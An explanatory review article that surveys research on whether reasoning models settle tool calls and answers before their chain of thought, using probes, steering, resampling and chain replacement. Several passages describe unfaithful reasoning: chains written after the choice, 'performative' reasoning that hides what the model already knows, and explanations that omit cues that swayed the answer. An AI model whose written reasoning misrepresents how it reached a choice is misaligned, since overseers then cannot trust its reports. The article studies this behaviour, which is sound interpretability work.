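# Whether reasoning models decide before or after their chain of thought

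## What it means for a model to decide before it thinks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, a passage of working in ordinary language, before it answers or acts. The chain reads like deliberation, with doubts and sometimes reversals before a final choice, so readers naturally assume that the choice came from the text. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether it does, or whether the model's internal state already contains the choice before the chain begins. Nearly all of their evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, and from narrow choices about whether to call a tool, whether to refuse a request, or which option to pick.

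### A request for a song

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to play "Baby Shark". The assistant runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, and its only tool is a function that sets the playback volume. The model can call that function anyway or reply in words. In the ordinary run, it first writes a short paragraph reasoning that the user wants a song, but that the only function changes the volume, which won't play anything. It then tells the user that it cannot play the song.

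Before any of that text exists, software splits the prompt into tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The prompt contains the tool description, the user's request and some formatting markers, the last of which open the model's turn. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer updates using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, each vector has 2,880 numbers. At the last prompt token, the computation has had access to the whole request and tool list. The activations at that token, before the model has produced anything, are the pre-generation state.

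The model uses the top layer's output at that position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so the top-scoring token is nearly always drawn when *T* is close to zero, and the others are drawn more often at higher values. Several of the studies use a temperature of 0.6, which is high enough for the same request to produce different chains on different runs, and occasionally different choices.

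The token drawn is the first reasoning token. Software adds it to the input after the prompt, the model computes activations for the new position, and software draws the next token. This repeats until the model produces a marker that closes the thinking block. The token right after that marker begins either a tool call or a reply. Esakkiraja and colleagues call it the decision token, although whether the model decides anything there is in dispute.

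At each step of the loop, the new position can draw on the activations at all earlier positions, including those of the prompt, so the request can affect the action without going through the written chain. When the model starts its reply about the song, it can use both the chain and whatever it computed over the tool list before the chain began. An action can therefore agree perfectly with the reasoning above it without depending on that reasoning.

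A chat model that replies straight away can form its choice in only one place, the boundary between prompt and response, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* for the choice to refuse a harmful request. A reasoning model has many more places where the choice could form. In the song example, the state at the last prompt token might already lean towards not calling the tool. The opening sentence might tip the choice, since a chain that starts with a search for a playback function is heading in a different direction from one that starts with possible uses for the volume function. The choice might also form in the middle, at the sentence about the mismatch, or only when thinking ends and the model has to turn a finished chain into an action. There may be no single moment, since a lean can be present at the start, fade, and come back.

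### Four things "already decided" can mean

If someone says that the model in the song run has already decided against the tool by the last prompt token, they could mean four different things, which researchers test with different methods.

The weakest claim is that the choice is *readable*, meaning that an observer who sees only the activations at that moment can predict what the model will do. Researchers make this prediction with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations from many runs, each labeled with the choice the model ended up making. Esakkiraja and colleagues use logistic regression, which computes a sum of the activations with learned weights and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. For the song request, their probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, correctly predicting that the model would not make one.

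Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen run that ended in a tool call higher than a randomly chosen run that did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks requests against each other, so even a very high AUROC doesn't show how firm the model's choice is on any one request.

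A stronger claim is that the choice is *steerable*, meaning that changing the state changes the choice. To test this, researchers average the activations over runs that ended in a tool call and subtract the average over runs that did not. This gives a vector **v** that points from "no call" to "call". During a new run, they add α**v** to the activations, where the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the final choice changes. In the song example, at α = 12, the chain of thought starts to include text about whether the user meant the volume function, and the run ends with the model setting the volume to 100.

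A flip alone means little, because a hard enough push in any direction can scramble a model. A careful experiment therefore repeats the test with an unrelated or random vector of similar size. In the song case, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from the pre-generation state but kept adding it while the model wrote. The steered run is good evidence that the direction affects the action, but much weaker evidence that the state at the last prompt token fixed the action by itself.

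Another claim is that the choice is *settled*, meaning that nearly all the continuations the model would produce from this moment end the same way. Resampling can test this without access to activations. Suppose we run the song request fifty times from the prompt. If forty-nine runs decline and one changes the volume, the choice was settled before the first word, whereas a split of thirty to twenty means it was open. Yamaguchi and colleagues refine this method to locate the source of the variation. They sample five chains per prompt and then five responses per chain, at a temperature of 0.6, and score each response for compliance from 0 to 1. If every response after one chain scores 0 and every response after another scores 1, the standard deviation is zero within each chain but 0.5 over the whole prompt. This difference shows that the outcome depended on which chain the model wrote.

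The strongest claim is that the model would make the same choice even if its chain of thought were replaced. One test is to paste the text from the steered song run, which ends in favor of calling the volume function, into the thinking block of an unmodified model. If the model still declines to call the function, its action did not depend on the written reasoning. Researchers have replaced chains with versions containing planted mistakes, chains from other problems, and rows of dots.

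Many of these replacement tests rely on forced answering, which is also useful on its own. The experimenter cuts the chain at some point, closes the thinking block, adds the opening words of an answer and lets the model complete it immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence, which gives a sequence of answers *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ is the model's answer with no reasoning. Each answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning at that point.

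### How they come apart

The song example shows that these claims are independent. The probe's 0.16 might come from a state that encodes only the fact that no listed tool plays audio. Requests of that sort usually end without a call, so this fact predicts the choice even if the model has not started choosing. A settled choice, where all fifty runs decline, does not show an early decision either. In each chain, the model may have gone through the tool list, found no player and declined for that reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model can make its choice during the chain and still reach the same outcome every time. Disagreement among continuations is more informative, because it shows that the choice was still open at that point. If the fifty runs do depend on going through the list, replacing the chain with one that misreports the list should reverse the action.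 The choice would then be settled but not independent of the text.

Whether a model's answer survives replacing its chain of thought can depend on the replacement. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned chat models, which had no reasoning training and wrote a chain only when prompted to, on four kinds of two-option question. For questions the models had answered correctly, replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Substituting a chain with a mistake that argued for the opposite answer changed many more, including more than half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. The models did not need the chain to get the anachronisms right, yet they often followed a bad one. Cox and colleagues use the ellipsis result to test whether the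 answer forms before the chain, and treat whether the chain can later override it as a separate question. That seems right, but a study that claims an answer survives replacing the chain has to specify the replacement used.

Forced answering and resampling can disagree about the same point in a chain of thought. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 90 points in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at which it already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. At each point they inserted a remark, written as if by the model, saying that it had made an error and that the answer was really some wrong value. When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the right answer in 32.2% of cases and the planted value in 64.4%. When allowed to continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without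 the remark. Forced answers alone would therefore suggest that the remark had changed the model's choice, even though resampling shows almost no effect on the final answer. This is a reason not to treat a forced answer as a prediction of where the chain will end. However, the study used one very small model on problems with checkable answers, where the model can recover from an error by recalculating, and a choice about a tool may well behave differently.

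The mathematics in the same paper is also relevant to probes. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the chance that an answer forced now is correct from the chance that the eventual answer will be. An accurate forecast of the eventual answer already averages over everything the remaining reasoning might do, so its next revision is zero on average, which makes the sequence of forecasts a martingale. Two chains can both have a 50% forecast throughout, while an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Similarly, in the song example, a probe that forecasts the final action equally well at the start and the end of the chain doesn't settle whether the chain contributed to that action, because the model might have done something else if forced to act at the start.

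Researchers can also read something about a model's choice from activations where steering hardly changes that choice, even though changing the text changes it easily. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze with a key to collect and a locked door to pass. From the activations over the last dozen reasoning tokens before a forced action, they could predict how decided the model was, meaning how strongly its probabilities concentrated on one move. The rank correlation was 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. Steering at the same place with a vector associated with a given move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, and a random vector of the same size did just as well. When they instead gave the model a chain of thought from a different decision, it assigned a probability of about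 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to that chain, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. Comparing the probe with steering is slightly unfair, because the probe predicted only how decided the model was, while steering was meant to change which move it chose. Okcu and colleagues also note that their failed edits do not prove that the model makes no use of the information.

These papers use "commitment" in at least three ways. For Okcu and colleagues, it is the earliest point after which the forced action stops changing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) places it at the sentence that produces the largest single jump in the model's confidence when forced to answer. Zhou and colleagues use it for the probability that an answer forced now is correct. None of these is the same as agreement among the model's own continuations. Two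 other terms describe the chain of thought itself. Reasoning is *post-hoc* if the model writes it after the choice was settled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *performative* if the model is internally confident of its answer but the text continues as though the question were open. The paper tests for this by applying a probe and forced answering to a partial chain, and by giving the same partial chain to a second language model that sees only the text. If the probe can identify the answer well before the second model can, the text is leaving out information the first model already has.

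### Where the question came from

The suspicion is older than reasoning models. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed, as Esakkiraja and colleagues summarise it, that a model can rely on a hidden cue and leave it out of its explanation. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues markedly more often than other models do. They still often leave them out. *Lie to Me* (2026) measures how often a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that swayed its answer, and reports averages from 39.8% for the worst model to 74.6% for the best. An omitted cue doesn't show when the model decided, though, because the explanation would be equally incomplete whether the cue fixed the answer before the chain began or influenced the reasoning partway through.

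Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, came closer to testing when a model decides. They prompted a 175-billion-parameter chat model to reason step by step on eight multiple-choice tasks, then altered its reasoning. In one test they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model write the rest and checked whether the answer changed. They also replaced the chain with dots to test whether the extra computing time alone explained the gain in accuracy, and it did not.

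The chain changed less than 10% of answers on two sets of school science questions and one of elementary science facts, but more than 60% on algebra word problems. Larger and more capable models generally relied less on their chains. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not necessarily cause an answer just because it comes before it in the text, a point much later work builds on. They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a chain written after the choice is made may happen to state the considerations that produced it.

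These chains were short, averaging four sentences, and came from a model that had not been trained to deliberate. The experimenters worked only with the text. By 2026, models trained with rewards for the outcome wrote chains of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and researchers could use probes and steering to study a model's state before the chain began. Esakkiraja and colleagues asked whether a reasoning model thinks first and then decides or decides first and then thinks, and they used the choice to call a tool to argue that the decision comes early. The same year, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) named the two orders "think-then-act" and "decide-then-explain" for models that act on visual input. In that study, the experimenters impose the order by having the model output its decision either after the explanation or before it.

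A model that is free to decide before or after it reasons may not always follow the same order. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must choose whether to intervene or hold back. With thinking switched off, a probe predicted the choice before the model wrote any text with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text-based baseline. This is expected, because without a chain of thought the action has to come from the prompt. In the model that reasoned first, the probe did about as well as the text alone for most of the chain, and predicted the choice reliably only near the end, where its AUROC reached 0.976.

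## Reading the choice from the model's state before the first thinking token

Esakkiraja and colleagues found nearly the reverse for tool calls. At the last prompt token, their probes predicted very accurately whether a reasoning model would call a tool, but they were less accurate once the chain of thought had begun.

### Predicting a tool call

The study focuses on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B (the model in the song example) and GLM-Z1-9B, and an appendix adds gpt-oss-20b. Most of the requests come from When2Call, an NVIDIA benchmark that tests whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, rather than whether it gets the syntax right. Its test set has 3,652 multiple-choice items and 300 more that a language model grades. Each item has a user's request, a list of tools, which may be empty, and a label for the correct action. In about 57% of items the model should call a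 tool. In the others it should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that its tools cannot help, and Esakkiraja and colleagues treat all of these as "no tool". They built a second test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) by combining requests that match none of the listed tools with simple requests that match one.

They let each model reason and act as usual, then ran the prompt and output through it again in a single pass and recorded the activations at nine positions, from the last prompt token to the decision token. The activations at the last prompt token are the same in this replay as they were before the model began reasoning, so a probe at that position has no access to the reasoning.

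For each position, and for roughly every fourth layer, they trained a separate logistic regression to predict whether the run ended in a tool call. They evaluated these probes with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the runs, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every run had been used for testing. At the last prompt token, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The strongest probes were in the middle and later layers. Choosing the best layer by its score inflates the result a little, but probably not enough to matter when the scores are this high.

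Esakkiraja and colleagues describe these scores as confidence, but the scores reflect only ranking. A more relevant figure comes from their comparison of each probe's yes-or-no predictions, using a cutoff of 0.5, at the last prompt token and at the end of thinking. The two predictions agreed in over 80% of runs, and the later one matched the action almost perfectly. Two unrelated predictors that each predicted "call" 57% of the time would agree in about 51% of runs. The early probe does far better than that, but its prediction could still be wrong in nearly one run in five. In those runs, the chain may have changed the outcome, or the probe may have misclassified a state that already favored the eventual action.

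The probes perform worst about 5% of the way into the chain, and on When2Call the dip extends to about 10%. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, as a way of checking the initial choice or of forcing longer reasoning. The dip may also come partly from differences between the tokens being probed. The last prompt token and the token that closes the thinking block are formatting markers, identical in every run, whereas the token 5% of the way through a chain can come from any word. The activations there also reflect that word, which could make the choice harder to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, because predictions recover later in the chain, where the tokens also vary.

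With gpt-oss-20b at medium or high reasoning effort, the curves have the same shape, with strong prediction before the chain, an early dip and a recovery. But the early and final predictions agree less than in the other two models, so the early prediction is a less reliable guide to what gpt-oss-20b will do.

In one of the easier cases, Qwen3-4B received a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton and had a tool that searches for hair stylists by city. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992, and the model made the call. As with the song, the probe may only be detecting whether a listed tool matches the request.

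### Needing a tool and calling one

A model's state before generation also contains information about whether the model needs a tool, which is easily confused with whether it will use one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 18 task environments with easy, medium and hard versions of each task. Arithmetic tasks range from sums like 20 + 20 to calculations with numbers in the trillions, and factual tasks range from naming the capital of France to answering questions about invented entities that no training data could cover. They counted a tool as necessary for a particular model if the model failed the task without tools.

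The probe, a logistic regression, was trained on 900 tasks using the activations from all layers together at the last prompt token, then tested on 2,250 other tasks. Across six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, its AUROC ranged from 0.894 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.957 for Qwen3-14B. In every model, the probe did worst on the medium tasks, where it is least obvious whether the model can solve the task on its own.

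Sun and colleagues' labels record whether the model can do a task without a tool, and models often call tools they don't need, so this result does not replicate that of Esakkiraja and colleagues, even though the position, type of probe and scores are similar. With no special instructions, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. On Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues also used the model's own probability of starting a tool call to decide when to allow one. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 90.4% when the probe decided. The probability of a call is thus a poorer guide to whether the model needs a tool than other information in the same state.

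Sun and colleagues conclude that models already represent when they need tools but fail to act on it, and that their written reasoning about the need is largely superficial. Their most striking evidence is weak. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, although the probe still had an AUROC above 0.9. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call, so the drop reflects a formatting failure and is little evidence about the quality of its reasoning.

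"Know" may also be too strong for what the probe detects. Large numbers are visible in the prompt, and a probe could learn that they usually indicate a hard task. As a check, Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, and used each probe in turn to control Qwen3-4B's tool calls. At the one setting where the comparison is clean, the necessity probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, against 82.2% with 0.469 for the difficulty probe. Neither was better at every setting, and they accept that the necessity probe may still depend on surface cues. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see, the necessity probe's AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80 without retraining. Retraining it on each set gave 0.64 to 0.84. Some of the high scores on the benchmark therefore probably come from the sharp contrast between its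 easy and hard tasks.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured both whether a model needed a tool and whether it called one. They gave two Qwen3 models and two Llama models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary for an item if the model answered incorrectly in at least one of ten attempts without tools, and unnecessary otherwise. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

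The models' tool use did not match their need for the tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The errors went in both directions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 problems it could reliably solve alone, and failed to call it for only 140 where it needed help. Llama-3.2-3B did not call the calculator for 1,559 problems it could not reliably solve.

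Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the call. Both worked at many layers and positions in arithmetic, but the need probe was noticeably weaker on the factual questions. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular at the last prompt token in the late layers, which most directly determine the next token. This suggests that the model represents need and action separately, but the two could still be connected, because probes with perpendicular weights can pick up related information from different parts of the same activations.

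Cheng and colleagues also tested this distinction in practice by using the need probe to force or block the token that starts a tool call. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the mismatch between need and action from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic problems not used to train the probe. The state evidently contains information about need that the model does not use when it chooses. Their success in predicting the call itself is less surprising, because no chain of thought came between the state and the action.

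*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* examines which tool a model calls, rather than whether it calls one. It tests probes on 14 tools from the same airline-service benchmark, so recognizing the general subject of a request doesn't help in choosing between them. Across five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the probe's first guess was right in 61% to 89% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In two larger Gemma 3 models, the requests with the smallest gap between the internal signals for the two leading tools led to 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls as the requests with the largest gap.

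### Predicting an answer

Cox and colleagues tried to predict answers instead of actions. They tested five instruction-tuned models on whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a description of the order of three objects, whether a social act was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". They took the activations at the final colon, the last token before the model's own reasoning.

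Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. In each layer, they computed a direction **w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no), where **μ**(yes) and **μ**(no) are the average activations over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their steering vector the same way. The score for a new question with activations **x** is the cosine similarity between **x** and **w**, so a higher score predicts "yes". They used 500 questions per task to find the direction and another 500 to test it. They also shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, and had the probe predict the answer's meaning, so a habit of picking one letter could not produce a good result.

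The table gives the AUROC of the best layer for each model and task. The number in brackets is the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, when it writes a chain of thought instead of answering immediately.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social acts | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
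| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

The probe's ranking is almost perfect for anachronisms and social acts but much weaker for logical deduction, the task where the chain of thought raises accuracy most, by an average of 9.7 points. Cox and colleagues infer that the models compute the logical deduction answers during the chain, so the earlier state contains little information about them. They add that probe scores are generally lower on tasks where the chain is more useful.

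That account is plausible, but it fits the table only loosely. The chain of thought helps almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, by 9.4 points on average, yet the probes average 0.91 on sports and 0.75 on logical deduction. Within logical deduction the relationship is reversed, since Gemma 2 9B gains the most from its chain and has the highest probe score, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest.

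Unreliable answers might explain this. Gemma 2 2B gets only about 62% of the logic questions right with or without a chain, and guessing would get about half. Cox and colleagues sampled all answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model that can't reliably solve a question may answer "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. The prompt is the same on both runs, so the state at the colon is too, and no probe could predict the difference. A low score can therefore mean that the model works out its answer in the chain, or that it never properly works it out at all. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rises from 65.4% to 89.6% with a chain, so the chain clearly helps it work out many of its answers. For Gemma 2 2B, the second explanation seems more likely.

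Cox and colleagues also applied the method to a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The method's AUROC was still above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other three tasks it was considerably lower than for the instruction-tuned models. They suggest that training a model to reason moves the computation of the answer into the chain of thought. They also found that steering had little effect on this model's answers.

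### Why the results differ for reasoning models

Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict a reasoning model's choice before it started to think, but Cox and colleagues' predictions were mostly much less accurate. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because both groups tested gpt-oss-20b. They may still contribute, since gpt-oss-20b's early predictions agreed with its final ones less often than those of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B did.

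Whether a model decides before its chain of thought may depend on the kind of choice. To decide whether a listed tool fits a request, a model mostly has to compare two pieces of text in the prompt. It can often recognize just as directly that an iPhone at the Battle of Iwo Jima is an anachronism. To decide whether the black book is leftmost, it has to combine several statements about order, and a model that has learned to write out intermediate steps may not do this until its chain of thought.

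The questions about social acts don't fit this explanation as well. The chain barely changed the instruction-tuned models' accuracy on these questions, and the probe was nearly perfect, so the task seems to require little reasoning. Yet gpt-oss-20b's early state was much less informative on it. Perhaps a reasoning model leaves even an easy judgment open until it has written something. If so, it does not do this for every type of choice, given how well Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted its tool calls. The choice in *Why2Speak* was also about an action, yet the probe on the reasoning model was little better than the text until near the end, so we can't say that reasoning models settle actions early and answers late.

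The probes differ as well. A probe based on the difference between two averages gives heavy weight to any activation whose average changes with the answer, even if that activation also varies widely for unrelated reasons. Logistic regression can learn to discount such an activation or use others to correct for the unrelated variation. The simpler method clearly worked well enough for instruction-tuned models on three of the tasks, but it might miss information that gpt-oss-20b stores in a form that is harder to read this way. Neither group tried the other's probe on its own data. Training a logistic regression on the gpt-oss-20b activations from the social and sports questions would be an easy way to find out how much the method matters.

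AUROC also depends on the mix of cases. Both tool benchmarks include many requests that no available tool suits, and these are easy to rank below requests with an obvious match. Testing on borderline requests, where sensible people might disagree about using the tool, could bring the scores for tool calls closer to those for logic. The type of choice and the share of clear-cut cases seem the most likely reasons for the disagreement, but the evidence is not enough to separate their effects from the probe's.

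### Predicting the length of the reasoning and its success

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the number of reasoning tokens is also predictable this early, using a linear probe on the activations of the question alone. The paper also identifies directions in the activations whose magnitude affects how long the model reasons, possibly by changing the score of the token that ends thinking. Most of its experiments use Qwen models, so the result may not hold for other model families.

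A probe could use the expected chain length to predict the action if runs that end in a tool call tend to be longer or shorter than the others. Esakkiraja and colleagues report chain lengths for their unsteered test runs, which allow a rough check. For GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, chains that ended in a tool call averaged about 720 tokens, against about 320 for the rest. On BFCL the order reversed, with about 470 tokens for calls and 710 for the rest. A probe that detected only the expected length would therefore have some success in predicting this model's action on either benchmark. For Qwen3-4B the averages are much closer, at roughly 360 and 320 tokens on When2Call and 310 and 370 on BFCL, so length is unlikely to explain much of the probe's high scores on that model.

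*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) similarly uses linear probes on pre-generation activations to predict how likely a model is to solve a problem, on four sets of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks. The difficulty these probes detect is specific to the model. It differs systematically from human judgments and changes with the way the model samples its output. The tool-necessity probe of Sun and colleagues is nearly a probe of this kind, since its label records whether the model fails when it answers unaided.

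The probes in this work estimate a success rate, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. If a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, a good probe should output about 0.5 every time, which does not show whether a particular attempt will succeed.

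## Why a predictable choice need not be a decision already made

The same limit applies to choices. A probe at the last prompt token may only be estimating how often similar requests end in a tool call. Esakkiraja and colleagues nevertheless conclude from probing and steering that "action decisions can be made before visible reasoning begins".

Inferring an early decision from an accurate probe requires three assumptions. The first is that the probe detects the model's choice and not just a fact about the request that usually goes with it. The second is that the model uses what the probe detects. The third is that the chain of thought won't change the outcome, since a model has hardly decided if the next 300 tokens can overturn its lean. A high AUROC doesn't establish any of these. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes more generally that a probe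 can decode a property very accurately even if the model doesn't use it.

### When the prompt fixes the choice

If a choice depends mostly on the prompt, an observer can predict it from the prompt, whatever process produces it. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil who is good at long division to work out 8,611 ÷ 79. The teacher can predict that the pupil will write 109, but the pupil doesn't know the answer until she has done the division.

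Good reasoning makes it harder to tell a predictable choice from a decision already made. Every item in When2Call has a correct action, which depends only on the request and the tools. If a model always reasoned its way to the correct action, anyone who could recognize that action in advance could predict the model's choice perfectly. We would therefore expect a high probe score both from a model that decides early and from one that reasons reliably about requests whose correct action is easy to detect.

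Greedy decoding, which uses a temperature of zero, is the extreme case. The software always takes the top-scoring token, so the prompt determines the whole run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. It determines even the answer to a problem that the model can solve only by writing out the steps, so the fact that an answer is fixed in advance doesn't show when the model works it out. Sampling at a higher temperature only adds random numbers to the inputs, and fixing those numbers in advance makes the run predictable again.

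With greedy decoding, the activations over the whole prompt and the model's weights are enough to reproduce the entire run. A powerful enough probe with access to both could in principle predict every action by carrying out the rest of the model's reasoning itself. A claim about early decisions therefore has to be about what the model has already computed by the end of the prompt, and the probe has to be simple to give that claim much support.

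Probe scores can also change with the decoding method even when the model's state does not. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the AUROC for predicting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's success on mathematics problems was 0.84 when success meant a correct greedy answer, and 0.76 when it meant that the most common of five sampled answers was correct. The paper suggests that greedy decoding removes noise from the outcome, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B had a lower AUROC for greedy answers (0.68) than for majority answers (0.85). The state before the answer is the same under both methods, so the difference in score has to come from how the outcome is defined and produced.

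### A worked example

Suppose we run a reasoning model once on each of 1,000 requests. On 300 of them it would always call a tool, and on another 300 it never would. On the other 400, it has an even chance of calling one, depending on which chain of thought it happens to write. On average, 500 runs end in a call, 300 from the first group and 200 from the third. A probe that can only recognize which group a request belongs to gives the three groups scores of 1, 0 and 0.5.

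The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random run that ended in a call above a random run that did not, with ties counting as half. Each of the two runs has a 40% chance of coming from a mixed request, so both do with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the probe then scores them equally. In every other pairing, it gives the run with the call the higher score. The AUROC is therefore 0.84 + 0.08 = 0.92. If the probe must predict yes or no, it is right on all 600 fixed requests and about half of the 400 mixed ones, which is 80% overall. No probe at the last prompt token could do better, because the state there is the same on every run of the same request. These scores are high even though the chain alone decided 400 of the 1,000 cases.

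Now suppose instead that all 1,000 requests have a fixed outcome, 500 each way, but the probe is worse. It classifies 300 requests of each kind correctly and gives the remaining 400 a score of 0.5. Its AUROC is again 0.92 and its accuracy 80%. Here the chain never changes the outcome, and all the errors come from the probe. Because AUROC and accuracy are the same in both situations, we can't use them to tell which one we are in.

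More generally, if a share *m* of requests has even odds and the rest are already settled, half for each outcome, the best possible AUROC is 1 − *m*²/2 and the best possible accuracy is 1 − *m*/2. Because *m* is squared, the AUROC stays high even when many requests have even odds. An AUROC of 0.99 is possible when 14% of requests have even odds, and 0.95 is possible when 32% do, although the best accuracy is then only 84%. On this simple model, even where Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95, up to about a third of the requests could have had even odds when the chain of thought began.

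If half of the requests had been open, the formula would have limited any probe's score to 0.875. The published figures therefore show that most of these tool calls were predictable from the request. It is unclear whether the remaining errors come from the probe or from choices the model had yet to make.

Repeating each request would distinguish the two versions of the example. In the first version, ten runs of a mixed request would almost always include both outcomes, since ten fair coin flips all land the same way only about once in 500 tries. In the second, all ten runs would end the same way. A study could then report the probe's score separately for requests with one outcome and requests with several, and check which group contains the probe's errors.

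One could also put a number on the role of the prompt. If *Y* is 1 for a call and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the chance that a given request ends in a call, then

Var(*Y*) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)].

Var(*p*) measures how much the outcome varies from one request to another, and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] measures how much it varies between runs of the same request. In the first version, these terms are 0.15 and 0.10, so the prompt accounts for 60% of the variance. In the second, they are 0.25 and 0, so the prompt accounts for all of the variance.

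Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such breakdown for tool calls. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, report one for other choices, such as whether to refuse a request or side with a user who was in the wrong. They sampled ten responses per prompt from four open-weight reasoning models. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced more than one outcome.

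These figures probably overstate how many choices were truly open. The temperature was 1.0, which is fairly high, and a prompt with odds of 95 to 5 would still show both outcomes in about 40% of sets of ten runs. For the same reason, a prompt with a single outcome in ten runs may not be completely fixed. Kortukov and colleagues also say that where all ten runs agree, the model has effectively decided before reasoning. That doesn't follow, because the model may reach the same decision through its reasoning every time.

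### What the probe may be reading

Even on requests with a fixed outcome, the probe may be detecting a feature of the prompt rather than anything like an intention. That feature could be the lack of a suitable tool in the case of tool calls, as in the song example, or a harmful topic in the case of refusals.

It is hard to distinguish a decision from information that merely predicts it, because everything in the pre-generation state is computed from the prompt, including any intention the model may have. A representation of "no suitable tool" and a representation of "I won't call one" could carry exactly the same information about a set of requests, but the model uses them differently. A model can represent the lack of a suitable tool and still have to decide whether to call one, perhaps in the chain of thought.

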